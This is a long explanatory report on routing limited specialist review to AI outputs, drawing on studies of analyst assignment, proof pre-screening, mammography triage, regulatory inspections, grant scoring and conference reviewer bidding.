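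The program first used past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst was to judge a given application correctly. It needed only one analyst's decision per application, which is realistic because few organisations pay nine people to judge the same case. It then assigned a whole batch of applications at once. The main alternative assigned applications one at a time, each to the analyst who looked best for it, or to the next best if that analyst had no capacity left. This can use up an analyst's time on easy applications before a harder one arrives.

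The new method reduced the total penalty for mistakes by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than every alternative in five of six scenarios, which differed in how many applications the AI system flagged and how large the penalty for false alarms was. In the sixth, it was no better than random assignment. In that scenario, false alarms carried the smallest penalty, and the program did worse than chance at predicting which analysts would be right.

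Alves and colleagues trained the program on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. Field C's specialists would need almost 14 years to make that many between them. The analysts were also simulated by formulas whose error rates depended on an application's features, so the test shows that the program can learn that kind of pattern, but not how real analysts would respond to getting only the cases that suit them.

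If such a system sends skilled analysts the hardest cases, their measured accuracy will fall, and a manager may conclude that they have become worse. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh training data.

### Asking a person about part of a document

An organisation can also save specialists' time by asking them to judge only part of an output. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, in 2019 and 2021. An AI system scored ten aspects of each paper. A rule then chose which aspects to ask a person about, and a statistical model combined the answers with the AI scores to predict the paper's average reviewer rating.

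GPT-5-mini's direct ratings were off by an average of 1.87 points on a ten-point scale, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Fitting a model to its scores on the ten aspects reduced the average error to about 0.70. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as using human judgments on all ten without the AI scores (0.481). With each of the two other AI systems tested, adding human judgments on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of the error from human judgments alone.

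At that budget, the rule always chose the same three aspects: whether the evidence supports the claims, the work's originality, and its significance, so a fixed checklist would have worked just as well. Choosing aspects at random increased the average error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. Choosing the aspects on which the AI system and the reviewers were expected to disagree most was also considerably worse, because people can disagree strongly with an AI system about something that hardly affects their final rating.

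Predicted disagreement can still be useful when disagreement indicates an error. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (2026) describes a system that monitors an AI model's written reasoning while the model labels an item, and calls in a person as soon as the label seems likely to differ from a human one. Human labels count as correct in that task, so any disagreement is an error by the model. With a fixed amount of human labelling, this approach was more accurate than the alternatives tested.

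The rule from Tan and colleagues never selected ethics for human judgment. Reviewers discussed ethics in fewer than 4% of reviews, so human judgments of it barely varied and did little to predict ratings. Under this rule, nobody would be asked to check for a rare but serious ethical problem. Tan and colleagues recommend always asking a person about such aspects. Doing this for ethics required one more question per paper and changed the average error by at most 0.0071 points. They also recommend sending a random share of papers for full review.

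The good results are probably somewhat optimistic because the test predicted reviewers' ratings from their own written reviews. An AI system extracted judgments about individual aspects from those reviews, and reviewers were not asked for them directly. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' ratings, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten did, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test.

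More importantly for specialist work, the test measured how well a rule matched reviewers' ratings, not whether the work was correct. If every reviewer missed a fatal error, a rule that also missed it would score well. The time savings are also unclear, because a reviewer who judges only whether a proof's claims are supported may still have to read the whole proof.

### Rejecting invalid proofs before specialists see them

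AI pre-screening removes some outputs before any specialist reads them. When valid outputs are rare, rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, which is much worse than wasting some of a specialist's time on an invalid one. Nie and colleagues therefore propose one-sided verification, which sets a limit on the false-rejection rate and then rejects as many invalid outputs as possible within that limit.

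Their formula for the number of outputs a specialist reads per valid one gives the work saved. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate proofs and 5% are valid. Without a filter, a specialist reads 20 proofs for each valid one. A filter that rejects 62% of the invalid proofs leaves 361 of the 950. If its false-rejection rate is 5%, it also keeps 47.5 of the 50 valid proofs on average. The specialist then reads 408.5 proofs to find 47.5 valid ones, or 8.6 for each. On average, the filter also rejects 2.5 valid proofs, which nobody reads.

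Reducing the false-rejection rate to zero would lower this workload only slightly, from 8.6 to 8.2. Halving the number of invalid proofs that pass would lower it to 4.8. An organisation that considered only reviewers' time would therefore have an incentive to accept more false rejections for a stricter filter, so the method needs an explicit limit on false rejections.

The filter from Nie and colleagues first has an AI model split a proof into parts and look for possible errors in each part and in the whole. Then, for each suspected error, it shows a model the full proof and asks 16 times whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects the proof if enough of the answers about any one error are yes. The idea is that checking one suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof.

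The test used 94 solutions to First Proof's research problems, 35 valid and 59 invalid. At a false-rejection rate of at most 5%, a filter that asked the open model gpt-oss-120b 16 times whether the whole proof was right rejected 36% of the invalid solutions. The two-stage filter rejected 58%, and extra training for the second stage raised this to 62%, the figure in the example above. Asking about the whole proof 64 times instead of 16 did not improve the result, so the two-stage filter's gain came from changing the question.

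Using deliberately weak models is a sensible way to study frontier problems with known answers, but it assumes that weak models make the same kinds of mistakes on today's problems as strong models make on harder ones. A strong checker might share more blind spots with the equally strong system that wrote the proof.

The filter was much better at rejecting invalid solutions to a university mathematics competition, where the trained version rejected 90% of them. If 5% of candidates were valid, reviewers would do about 3 reviews per valid result instead of 8.6. Research problems have fewer qualified reviewers, so the filter saves proportionally less work where specialists are scarcer.

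The 5% limit on false rejections is also somewhat uncertain. In the main tests, Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the results. To check this on the competition problems, they set an untrained filter's threshold using 100 other valid solutions. The filter then wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions, which is within the limit, and correctly rejected 45 of 58 invalid ones. The 35 valid solutions to research problems are too few to establish such a low rate, since one false rejection among them is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

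Nie and colleagues also applied the method to 11 OpenAI preprints, this time with frontier models. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions remained valid after revision. It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over fifty years. Human checks and twelve rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

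These cases are good evidence that the method finds real errors, but they also show why a confirmed error shouldn't automatically lead to rejection. Rejecting every preprint with a non-trivial mistake would have discarded 11 papers whose main results could be saved. It would be better to send the suspected error in such a paper to its authors, or to give it to the specialist as a place to start reading. Neither exercise measured how many sound papers the method would wrongly reject.

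### Searching papers for counterexamples

In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to search for errors in arXiv papers that had no answer key. The model extracted the main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. MathArena then verified each counterexample and graded the severity of the error. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a blog post by one of the researchers, gives the results.

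| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The fall in major errors may have happened because many authors checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in the later period. But some of the later papers may also contain AI-written arguments in which a model has more trouble finding errors. Proofs and Prompts considers the first explanation likely and says the second may also contribute. The newer papers are safer for specialists to leave unread only to the extent that the first explanation accounts for the fall. The size of the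 fall is also uncertain, because the 1.5% represents two papers and the true share with errors that this method could find might be as high as 4.5%.

The actual error rates are at least as high as these figures. The model can fail to find a counterexample to a false theorem, and this method isn't designed to detect a broken proof of a true one. Specialists could estimate how much the search misses by reading a random sample of the papers in which it found nothing.

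Counterexamples are useful in fields with few specialists because a generalist could use them to confirm some errors without being qualified to judge the whole paper. For example, if a theorem says that every number of a certain kind is prime, anyone with a calculator can check a proposed exception. However, many counterexamples in modern mathematics are themselves hard to understand.

### Where recorded cases stop being a guide

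A replay holds people's behaviour fixed. A radiologist's recorded reading is the same whether the image is the fifth of the day or the two-hundredth, and whatever the length of the queue. But an allocation rule changes what reviewers see. Almost every answer in the review queues that Park and colleagues simulated was wrong. People working through such a queue might start to expect errors and reject valid answers, or they might check more carefully. Submitters could also learn which kinds of output escape review. A replay captures none of these effects, so the measured gain could be too high or too low.

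Recorded cases can only test a rule on errors that somebody has also recognised. Park and colleagues planted five kinds of error, and Shah and colleagues counted a disease as absent if most of the other radiologists missed it. When an AI system starts making a new kind of mistake, a rule tuned on old cases may give low priority to the outputs that contain it, and the rule's score on the old cases will not change.

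The fields with the fewest specialists usually have the fewest recorded cases too. These records may come mostly from outputs that reviewers found interesting, which would make them a poor guide to the rest. Data from a neighbouring field may not transfer either. Even within mathematics, the trained filter's rejection rate fell from 90% on competition problems to 62% on research problems.

Field C could build its own answer key by having its specialists review four randomly chosen outputs every week. After a year they would have 208 verdicts, including about 42 errors if they caught every one. If a proposed rule would have selected 80% of those errors for review, the margin of error on that figure would be about 12 percentage points either way. The field could then distinguish a good rule from a useless one, but probably not from a slightly worse one. Its specialists would also have spent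 the year reviewing random outputs instead of the ones that looked most dangerous.

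## Randomised trials of triage and reviewer assignment

A radiologist who knows that an AI system has rated a scan as dangerous may read it differently. Replaying old readings can't show how the reading would change, but a randomised trial can, because reviewers work under the new triage rule on randomly selected cases.

Trials should randomise which patients come under an allocation rule because the rule treats different cases differently. Suppose a hospital sends its riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Among 1,000 double-read scans there are 50 cancers, and the pair misses 10% of them, or five. Among 1,000 single-read scans there are two cancers, and the lone reader misses 30%, or 0.6 on average. The double-read scans have about eight times as many missed cancers, although the second reader is helping. If chance decides which patients come under the rule, the two groups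 will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The patients outside the rule then show what would have happened to the same kind of case under the old allocation.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each scan. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested whether an AI system could decide which scans needed both. They randomly assigned half of the 105,934 women to standard double reading and half to the AI procedure. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the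 system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The new procedure reduced the reading workload by 44%. If every scan got either one or two readings, about one in eight got a second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

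The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't prove that women are better off, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), which gives the final results, defines these as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers had set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure isn't worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the AI procedure met that standard.

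Other results were more clearly favourable. By the expert panel's figures, the share of cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers with AI.

The extra detections far outnumber the interval cancers avoided, at about 1.4 versus 0.2 per 1,000 women. On these figures, most of the additional tumours would have surfaced at the next screening or later, or never. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of these tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of cancers in the next screening round would be a stronger test.

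MASAI is good evidence for moving second reviews away from low-risk cases, but not for leaving those cases unread, because a radiologist read every scan. In field C, by contrast, no specialist reads sixteen of the twenty weekly outputs. The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from that of highlighting. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the system pointed to suspicious areas, and a third group with highlighting and double reading for everyone would have helped to separate the two effects.

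Breast screening is also an unusually good setting for triage. Radiologists repeat one task, and the developers had more than 200,000 scans to train and test the AI system. Field C would take almost 200 years to produce that many outputs. Later diagnoses also reveal many missed cancers without anyone rereading the scans, whereas a gap in a proof may stay hidden until somebody looks for it.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

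Human judgment can also guide triage. The Indian state of Gujarat has more polluting plants than its qualified inspectors can visit, so officials at the pollution regulator choose where to send them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of adding inspections that officials hadn't chosen.

In the experiment, half of the 960 plants were randomly assigned to get extra inspections. Each of those plants was due one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The officials who decided how to respond to violations didn't know which reports came from plants in the extra-inspection group.

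The inspection rate more than doubled, but compliance hardly improved. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) gives figures from a survey at the end of the experiment. Among plants that had not received a reminder letter about the rules, 59.5% of pollution readings were within the limits under ordinary inspection. Extra inspections raised this by about 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost five points.

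Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did little because they went to the wrong plants. These inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials chose themselves, and officials seldom acted on lesser violations. Estimates in the supplement imply that officials took no further action about 80% of the time after a reading of up to twice the limit, and about 70% of the time even after a reading more than five times the limit. Officials can close a plant or cut off its water or electricity, but their warning letters impose no direct cost. In *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* (Microeconomic Insights), the researchers attribute weak enforcement partly to this limited set of tools. An extra visit to a moderately dirty plant therefore rarely changed a decision, and it gave the owner little reason to fear another visit.

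Duflo and colleagues modelled how officials choose which plants to inspect, to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the number of inspections. Half of the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. In the model, the inspections that officials choose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate is less certain than a direct experimental result, because no group of plants in the experiment had random inspections instead of those chosen by officials.

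Officials managed this even though the regulator had taken pollution readings at only about two-fifths of the plants in the year before the experiment. Rough knowledge of where the worst violations are can therefore prevent far more harm than inspecting all plants equally. An organisation whose specialists have a fair idea of where an AI system fails should let them use that knowledge to choose what to review, and do only as many random reviews as it needs to estimate error rates and notice changes.

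This advice depends on having some prior knowledge. Gujarat's inspectors had visited the average plant about 1.2 times in the previous year, but specialists may never have looked at an AI system's work in a new field. The random inspections also let Duflo and colleagues estimate the value of the officials' judgment. An organisation can make a similar estimate by choosing a small share of its reviews by lottery, as some workplace-safety inspectors do, and comparing the errors found in those reviews with the errors found in reviews chosen by triage.

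### When the nearest specialist is the harshest

The choice of reviewer can also change the verdict. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real grant competition on endocrine disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Some evaluators had published on the disease area, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no link to it. They worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

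Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Closer evaluators gave lower scores. After adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators, the expected score was 0.86 points lower for the closest pairings than for the most distant. This is a moderate effect, given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Proposals were assigned to evaluators by lottery, so the difference can't be due to specialists getting worse proposals.

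If the grant result carries over to AI outputs, matching reviewers more closely to subjects could disadvantage niche work. Suppose an organisation releases outputs that score at least 6, and it has two equally good ones. A reviewer at a typical distance from the mainstream output's subject gives it 6.2. The niche output goes to one of the few people who work on exactly that subject, who scores it about 0.4 points lower, at about 5.8, so the organisation withholds it.

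Whether this is a problem depends on why specialists are harsher. Scores rose steadily with distance, and novelty made no detectable difference to the pattern. If specialists were marking down rivals to protect their own position, one would expect an especially large penalty for the closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also novel. The evaluator's seniority and sex made no detectable difference either, but these last comparisons used only 689 reviews, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

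Scores were about equally scattered at every distance, which suggests that distant evaluators didn't give higher scores simply because they were less certain. Uncertainty should make scores more scattered without necessarily making them higher. Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that specialists notice more, and that most of what takes expertise to notice counts against a proposal. Almost any medical researcher can see why a cure would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see why the proposed experiment won't work.

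This explanation is plausible, but nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the experiment can't show whose scores were more accurate. Boudreau and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by ranking the proposals using only the score from each one's closest evaluator. The average proposal moved 32 places from its position in the full group's ranking, while a random shuffle would have moved it about 50. Much of this could be noise, since one person's score is less reliable than an average of fourteen. When they corrected for evaluators' general leniency and for distance, the two rankings differed more, but only for the better proposals. They take this as a sign that specialists can see finer differences among good proposals.

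Closeness can also help an applicant. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, in which applicants who cited committee members' work were more likely to win. The committees' decisions on these applicants also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, which suggests that the committees were both more generous to them and better informed about their work. The committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals openly.

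Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty, as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After statistical adjustments, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with the penalty concentrated in the most novel fifth. This evidence is much weaker than the result on distance, because novelty can't be randomly assigned. It also comes from only about fifty proposals, and without the adjustments the gap was 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Very novel proposals may also have worse prospects on average. If the penalty is real and undeserved, AI outputs that use unfamiliar methods will probably face it too.

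Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores for each evaluator's habits and distance from the proposal. Field C has too few reviews to estimate such corrections well, but it could instead ask its specialists to identify a specific error whenever they reject an output. A colleague could then check whether the error is real, so a specialist's general severity would matter less.

### Reusing the lottery in conference assignments

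Boudreau and colleagues could assign proposals entirely at random because all their evaluators were medical researchers at one university. At a large conference, this would produce many terrible matches. But some conferences already randomise among reasonably good matches to prevent collusion. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can use this randomisation as an experiment with almost no extra work.

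The study covered two events from 2021 and 2022. TPDP, a workshop on protecting personal data in statistics, had 95 papers and 35 reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers at the stage studied. At both, the assignment software gave no reviewer much more than a 50% chance of getting any particular paper, so many papers went to someone other than the best match.

Their method, off-policy evaluation, uses reviews collected under one assignment rule to estimate how another would have performed. It uses the same weighting idea as a random audit. Each review counts as

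weight = probability of the pairing under the alternative rule / probability under the actual rule.

If a pairing had a 50% chance of happening and would be certain under the alternative rule, its review counts twice. If the alternative rule would never make that pairing, the review gets zero weight. Adding up the weighted quality ratings and dividing by the number of reviews estimates the average quality under the alternative rule. One set of reviews can therefore be used to test many rules, whereas earlier trials at the NeurIPS conference compared only a few options and required many additional reviews.

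The weighting can't account for pairings that had no chance of happening. Saveski and colleagues bound the effect of these pairings by giving them all the lowest possible rating, and then the highest. At the workshop, reviewers rated their expertise on each paper from 1 to 4, so if 10% of an alternative rule's pairings had been impossible, the bounds on its average rating would be 0.3 points apart. The range narrows if one assumes that a pairing with better affinity signals leads to a review that is at least as good. This assumption held in about 80% of the comparisons that the workshop data allowed and 76% at AAAI, so it is a reasonable guide but often wrong in individual cases.

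The workshop had given text similarity and reviewers' bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 75% and 90% would have matched papers with more expert reviewers, a conclusion that required no assumptions about the impossible pairings. Above 90%, there were too many such pairings to tell whether expertise would have improved. At AAAI, relying mostly on chosen subject areas instead of text similarity would have lowered expertise. Putting more weight on enthusiastic bids might have raised it slightly, so bids aren't necessarily a bad signal. Saveski and colleagues also note that reviewers may be more willing to return if they get papers they wanted.

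Removing the lottery would have made little difference to reviewers' expertise at either event. This is encouraging for organisations that want to experiment, but the method depends on most papers having several suitable reviewers, so it could work in a field with three specialists but not in a field with only one.

The quality measure is also weak for specialist review. Reviewers rated their own expertise, and someone can know a subject well and still miss an error. The method also assumes that a review's quality doesn't depend on the reviewer's other assignments, an assumption that is less likely to hold when a rule sends much more work to a few overloaded specialists.

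### What carries over to AI outputs

The four studies answer different questions, because chance decided something different in each.

| Study | What chance decided | What researchers measured | Where it transfers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Which women's scans went through AI triage and highlighting | Readings, cancers at screening, later cancers | Large fields with one repeated task, where errors come to light later |
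| Gujarat | Which plants got extra inspections | Pollution and compliance | Fields where specialists already know roughly where the worst errors are |
| Grant reviewers | Who scored each proposal | Scores, but not their accuracy | Comparing scores between fields with near and distant reviewers |
| Conference assignment | Which suitable reviewer got each paper | Reviewers' own ratings of their expertise | Fields with several qualified people for each output |

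None of these studies measured whether a review caught a real error in a field with few specialists. MASAI comes closest to measuring errors, but it took place in a field with many cases and enough radiologists for a second reader.

Field C could run a small trial. Each week, a coin toss would decide whether its four specialist reviews go to randomly chosen outputs or to the top of a ranking. Suppose the ranking raises the share of wrong outputs among those reviewed from 20% to 40%. Specialists who catch 80% of errors would find an error in 16% of reviews in the random weeks and 32% in the ranking weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need about 216 reviews, which would take just over a year. Nobody would have to read the remaining outputs to compare how many errors each method misses. The coin toss gives both sets of weeks the same expected number of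 errors, so the method that catches more also misses fewer.

This trial would count the errors specialists find without measuring harm, so a ranking could score best by directing them to many trivial errors. Specialists would need to record how serious each error was, and a trial that compared harm could take longer.

Checking directly what each rule missed, as MASAI did with interval cancers, would take far longer. Specialists would find errors in about 16% of the outputs left unread in random weeks and 12% of those left unread in ranking weeks. Detecting that smaller difference would take field C's specialists roughly eleven years of additional reviews.

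## What conference and grant records show about coverage

It would take about eleven years to find out what each review rule misses in Field C, but conferences and funders already have years of records on who reviews what. These records show which work attracts willing reviewers and how qualified its eventual reviewers feel, though they seldom show whether a review was right.

### Where reviewers go when they can choose

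Conference reviewers usually bid on papers after skimming a list of titles and abstracts. In 2016 the AI conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, had 2,425 papers and 3,242 active reviewers. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, half of the reviewers made 90% of the positive bids, and 1,201 made no more than two, although most had to review at least three papers.

The organisers assigned six reviewers to most papers, but 816 papers (34%) got five or fewer positive bids, and 278 (11%) got two or fewer. Also, 1,090 papers (45%) got no positive bids from area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers. This last figure is less worrying than it looks, because there were only 100 area chairs, each handling about 24 papers. Unless they bid on far more papers than that, any overlap in their interests would leave some papers without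 a bid.

Collecting more bids may still leave some papers with very few. In 2018, papers at IJCAI, another large AI conference, averaged almost 40 bids each, yet 140 papers (4%) had two or fewer (Rozencweig, Meir and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment*). If reviewers had spread their bids at random, almost no paper would have had so few.

Organisers may still find a suitable reviewer for a paper without bids, but that reviewer will often be less confident. Cabanac and Preuss (2013) studied 19,108 reviews from 42 conferences in *Capitalizing on order effects in the bids of peer-reviewed conferences*. In 42% of the reviews, the reviewer hadn't bid on the paper. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and those who had bid positively tended to be more confident. Half of all reviews had a confidence of 5 or less.

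Cabanac and Preuss conclude that encouraging positive bids may produce more confident reviews. This may be too optimistic, since people probably bid on papers they already understand, and persuading others to bid wouldn't give them that knowledge.

### What makes an orphan

Topic only partly explains why some papers interest none of the available reviewers. In *Mapping the Bid Behavior of Conference Referees*, Rodriguez, Bollen and Van de Sompel found only a weak link between a submission's subject and the bids it received at a 2005 conference on digital libraries. Their data contained no bids for 146 of the 264 submissions. The 264 include posters, demonstrations and tutorials, so the organisers may not have asked for bids on all of them.

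A paper's place in the list also affects how many bids it gets. Conference software usually numbers papers as they arrive and lists them in that order, so a paper submitted at the last minute appears at the bottom, where a tired reviewer may never see it. In 33 of the 42 conferences that Cabanac and Preuss studied, later papers drew fewer bids. If submission order made no difference, one would expect this in about 21.

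Late papers might also differ in other ways, such as having hastily written abstracts. To isolate the effect of position, Rozencweig and colleagues paid people on an online work platform to act as reviewers and showed them 550 real papers in random order. Participants earned more for getting papers that matched their assigned keywords, but they still favoured papers near the top.

### Moving neglected papers up the list

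Cabanac and Preuss recommend showing each reviewer the papers with the fewest bids first, but a reviewer who finds nothing relevant at the top may give up. *A SUPER\* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Fiez, Shah and Ratliff, 2020) therefore proposes an ordering that balances a paper's need for bids against its relevance to the reviewer.

Let s be the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work, from 0 to 1, and let g be the number of bids the paper already has. The simplest version of the algorithm ignores bids that later reviewers might make. Under the main assumptions that Fiez and colleagues make about how people bid, it sorts papers from the highest to the lowest value of

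s × (value of g + 1 bids − value of g bids) + λ × (2ˢ − 1).

The first part is the benefit to the paper of another bid, multiplied by s because reviewers are more likely to bid on work similar to their own. The second part is the benefit to the reviewer of seeing a relevant paper, weighted by λ. If a paper's bids are worth the square root of their number, the first bid adds 1 and the twenty-first adds about 0.11.

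With λ at 0.8, a paper with a similarity of 0.3 and no bids scores 0.48. A paper with a similarity of 0.4 and 20 bids scores 0.30, so it appears lower even though it suits the reviewer slightly better. A paper with no bids and a similarity of only 0.05 scores 0.08 and stays near the bottom.

Fiez and colleagues simulated bidding with similarity scores from the 2018 ICLR conference, aiming for six bids per paper. Their algorithm left about 60% fewer papers short of bids than listing papers by similarity or at random. Listing the papers with the fewest bids first did about as well on this measure, but it put many irrelevant papers at the top of reviewers' lists.

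They also simulated interdisciplinary papers that were a moderate match for two groups of reviewers and an ideal match for neither. The algorithm left 65% fewer of these papers short of bids than listing them by similarity did, and 50% fewer than listing them in random order. The simulated reviewers followed a bidding formula, so real reviewers might respond less. Extra bids from reviewers who only partly understand a paper also don't make up for the lack of a specialist.

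### Rewarding reviewers for neglected papers

Rozencweig and colleagues tried a different remedy with real reviewers at a 2021 workshop with 93 submissions. They randomly chose 28 of the 42 reviewers to see "bidding points" beside each paper. A paper was worth 100 points if it had three bids or fewer, 50 if it had six, and 25 if it had twelve. They asked each reviewer to bid on papers worth 800 points in total, which could mean eight neglected papers or 32 popular ones.

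The raw bid counts are almost no evidence that points work, because the group that saw points was twice as large as the group that didn't. Six papers in the first group ended up with fewer than three bids, compared with 47 in the second. If reviewers had made the same number of bids but chosen papers at random, there would have been about four such papers in the first group and 40 in the second. A fairer comparison used resampled groups of 14, and in these the shortage of bids shrank as reviewers who had seen points replaced those who hadn't. A few reviewers who responded strongly seem to have caused most of the improvement.

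In the online experiment, about a third of the participants who saw points shifted clearly towards neglected papers. They mainly chose neglected papers that were relevant to them, whereas moving a paper up the list attracted bids whether or not it was relevant. Points may therefore be the better way to steer specialists towards neglected work they can judge.

Another idea is to give reviewers credit for how much each review reduces uncertainty. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, simulated this for a platform where people choose what to review. If n equally reliable reviewers have scored a paper, the variance of their average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single score. One more review reduces it by σ²/(n(n + 1)). A second review therefore earns 45 times as much credit as a tenth.

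Without this credit, the simulated reviewers were nine times as likely to pick a paper with nine reviews as a paper with one. When those odds were multiplied by the credit, reviewers became five times as likely to pick the paper with one review, and coverage became much broader. This result depends on reviewers responding to credit in exactly this way, and Zahorodnii and colleagues describe the simulation as preliminary. Still, it shows how strong an incentive would have to be to overcome a preference for popular work.

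### How well software recognises expertise

If the right people don't bid, organisers have to rely on affinity scores. To test how accurate these are, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, asked 58 computer scientists to rate their expertise on papers they had recently read, from 1 (not qualified to review the paper) to 5 (able to judge every aspect). The team then checked whether the software's scores correctly showed which of two papers a person knew more about.

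The programs got 12% to 30% of easy pairs wrong, where the person had rated one paper at 4 or more and the other at 2 or less. They got 36% to 43% of hard pairs wrong, where the person had rated both papers at 4 or more but not equally. Guessing would get 50% wrong. The easy pairs matter more for coverage, since a mistake there could send a paper to someone who can't judge it. These error rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged participants to include papers that might fool the software.

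Newer programs do somewhat better. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RATE*, created a second test, LR-Bench, by asking researchers to rate their expertise on AI papers from 2024 and 2025. Their program, RATE, summarises each reviewer's publications as a list of keywords, so that one paper outside someone's usual field doesn't make them look like an expert in it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, trained an AI model to list the kinds of expertise a paper needs and check a reviewer's publications for each. If a paper's main contribution is an optimisation algorithm, MERIT looks for a reviewer who understands optimisation, not just one who knows the benchmark used to test it.

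The table shows how often each program ordered a pair correctly. TPMS is the Toronto Paper Matching System.

| Program | Stelmakh and colleagues' data | LR-Bench, two papers for one reviewer | LR-Bench, two reviewers for one paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPMS | 71.9% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| RATE | 80.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| MERIT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The last column is closest to the task of finding a specialist for a neglected paper, but it covers only about 150 pairs, so each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. In a separate test, MERIT classified reviewers as suitable or unsuitable, and 38% of those it classified as suitable had rated their own expertise at 3 or lower.

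### Why niche papers are harder

The hard pairs in these tests are papers that the same person knows well, rather than niche papers, and choosing the wrong one may do little harm. For a niche paper, the software has to find one of very few qualified people, and a mistake does more harm.

Suppose a program recognises 80% of qualified reviewers and wrongly approves only 1% of the others. For a topic that three people in a pool of 20,000 understand, it would approve two or three of them along with about 200 unqualified people. For a topic that 2,000 people understand, it would approve 1,600 of them and 180 others. The program's error rates are the same in both cases, but nearly everyone it approves for the niche topic is unqualified. A program that ranks reviewers could still do well if it put the specialists at the top, but a niche topic has only a few specialists to place there.

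Large fields also provide spare reviewers. If the program has an independent 20% chance of missing each qualified person, it will almost never miss all the experts on a topic that has ten, but it will miss a lone expert one time in five.

Existing tests provide little evidence about fields with few experts. LR-Bench drew its reviewers from people who had written papers with similar text, so it left out any specialist who describes the subject in different words. Yang and colleagues trained MERIT only on reviewers with at least three publications and acknowledge that they didn't test it where expertise is scarce.

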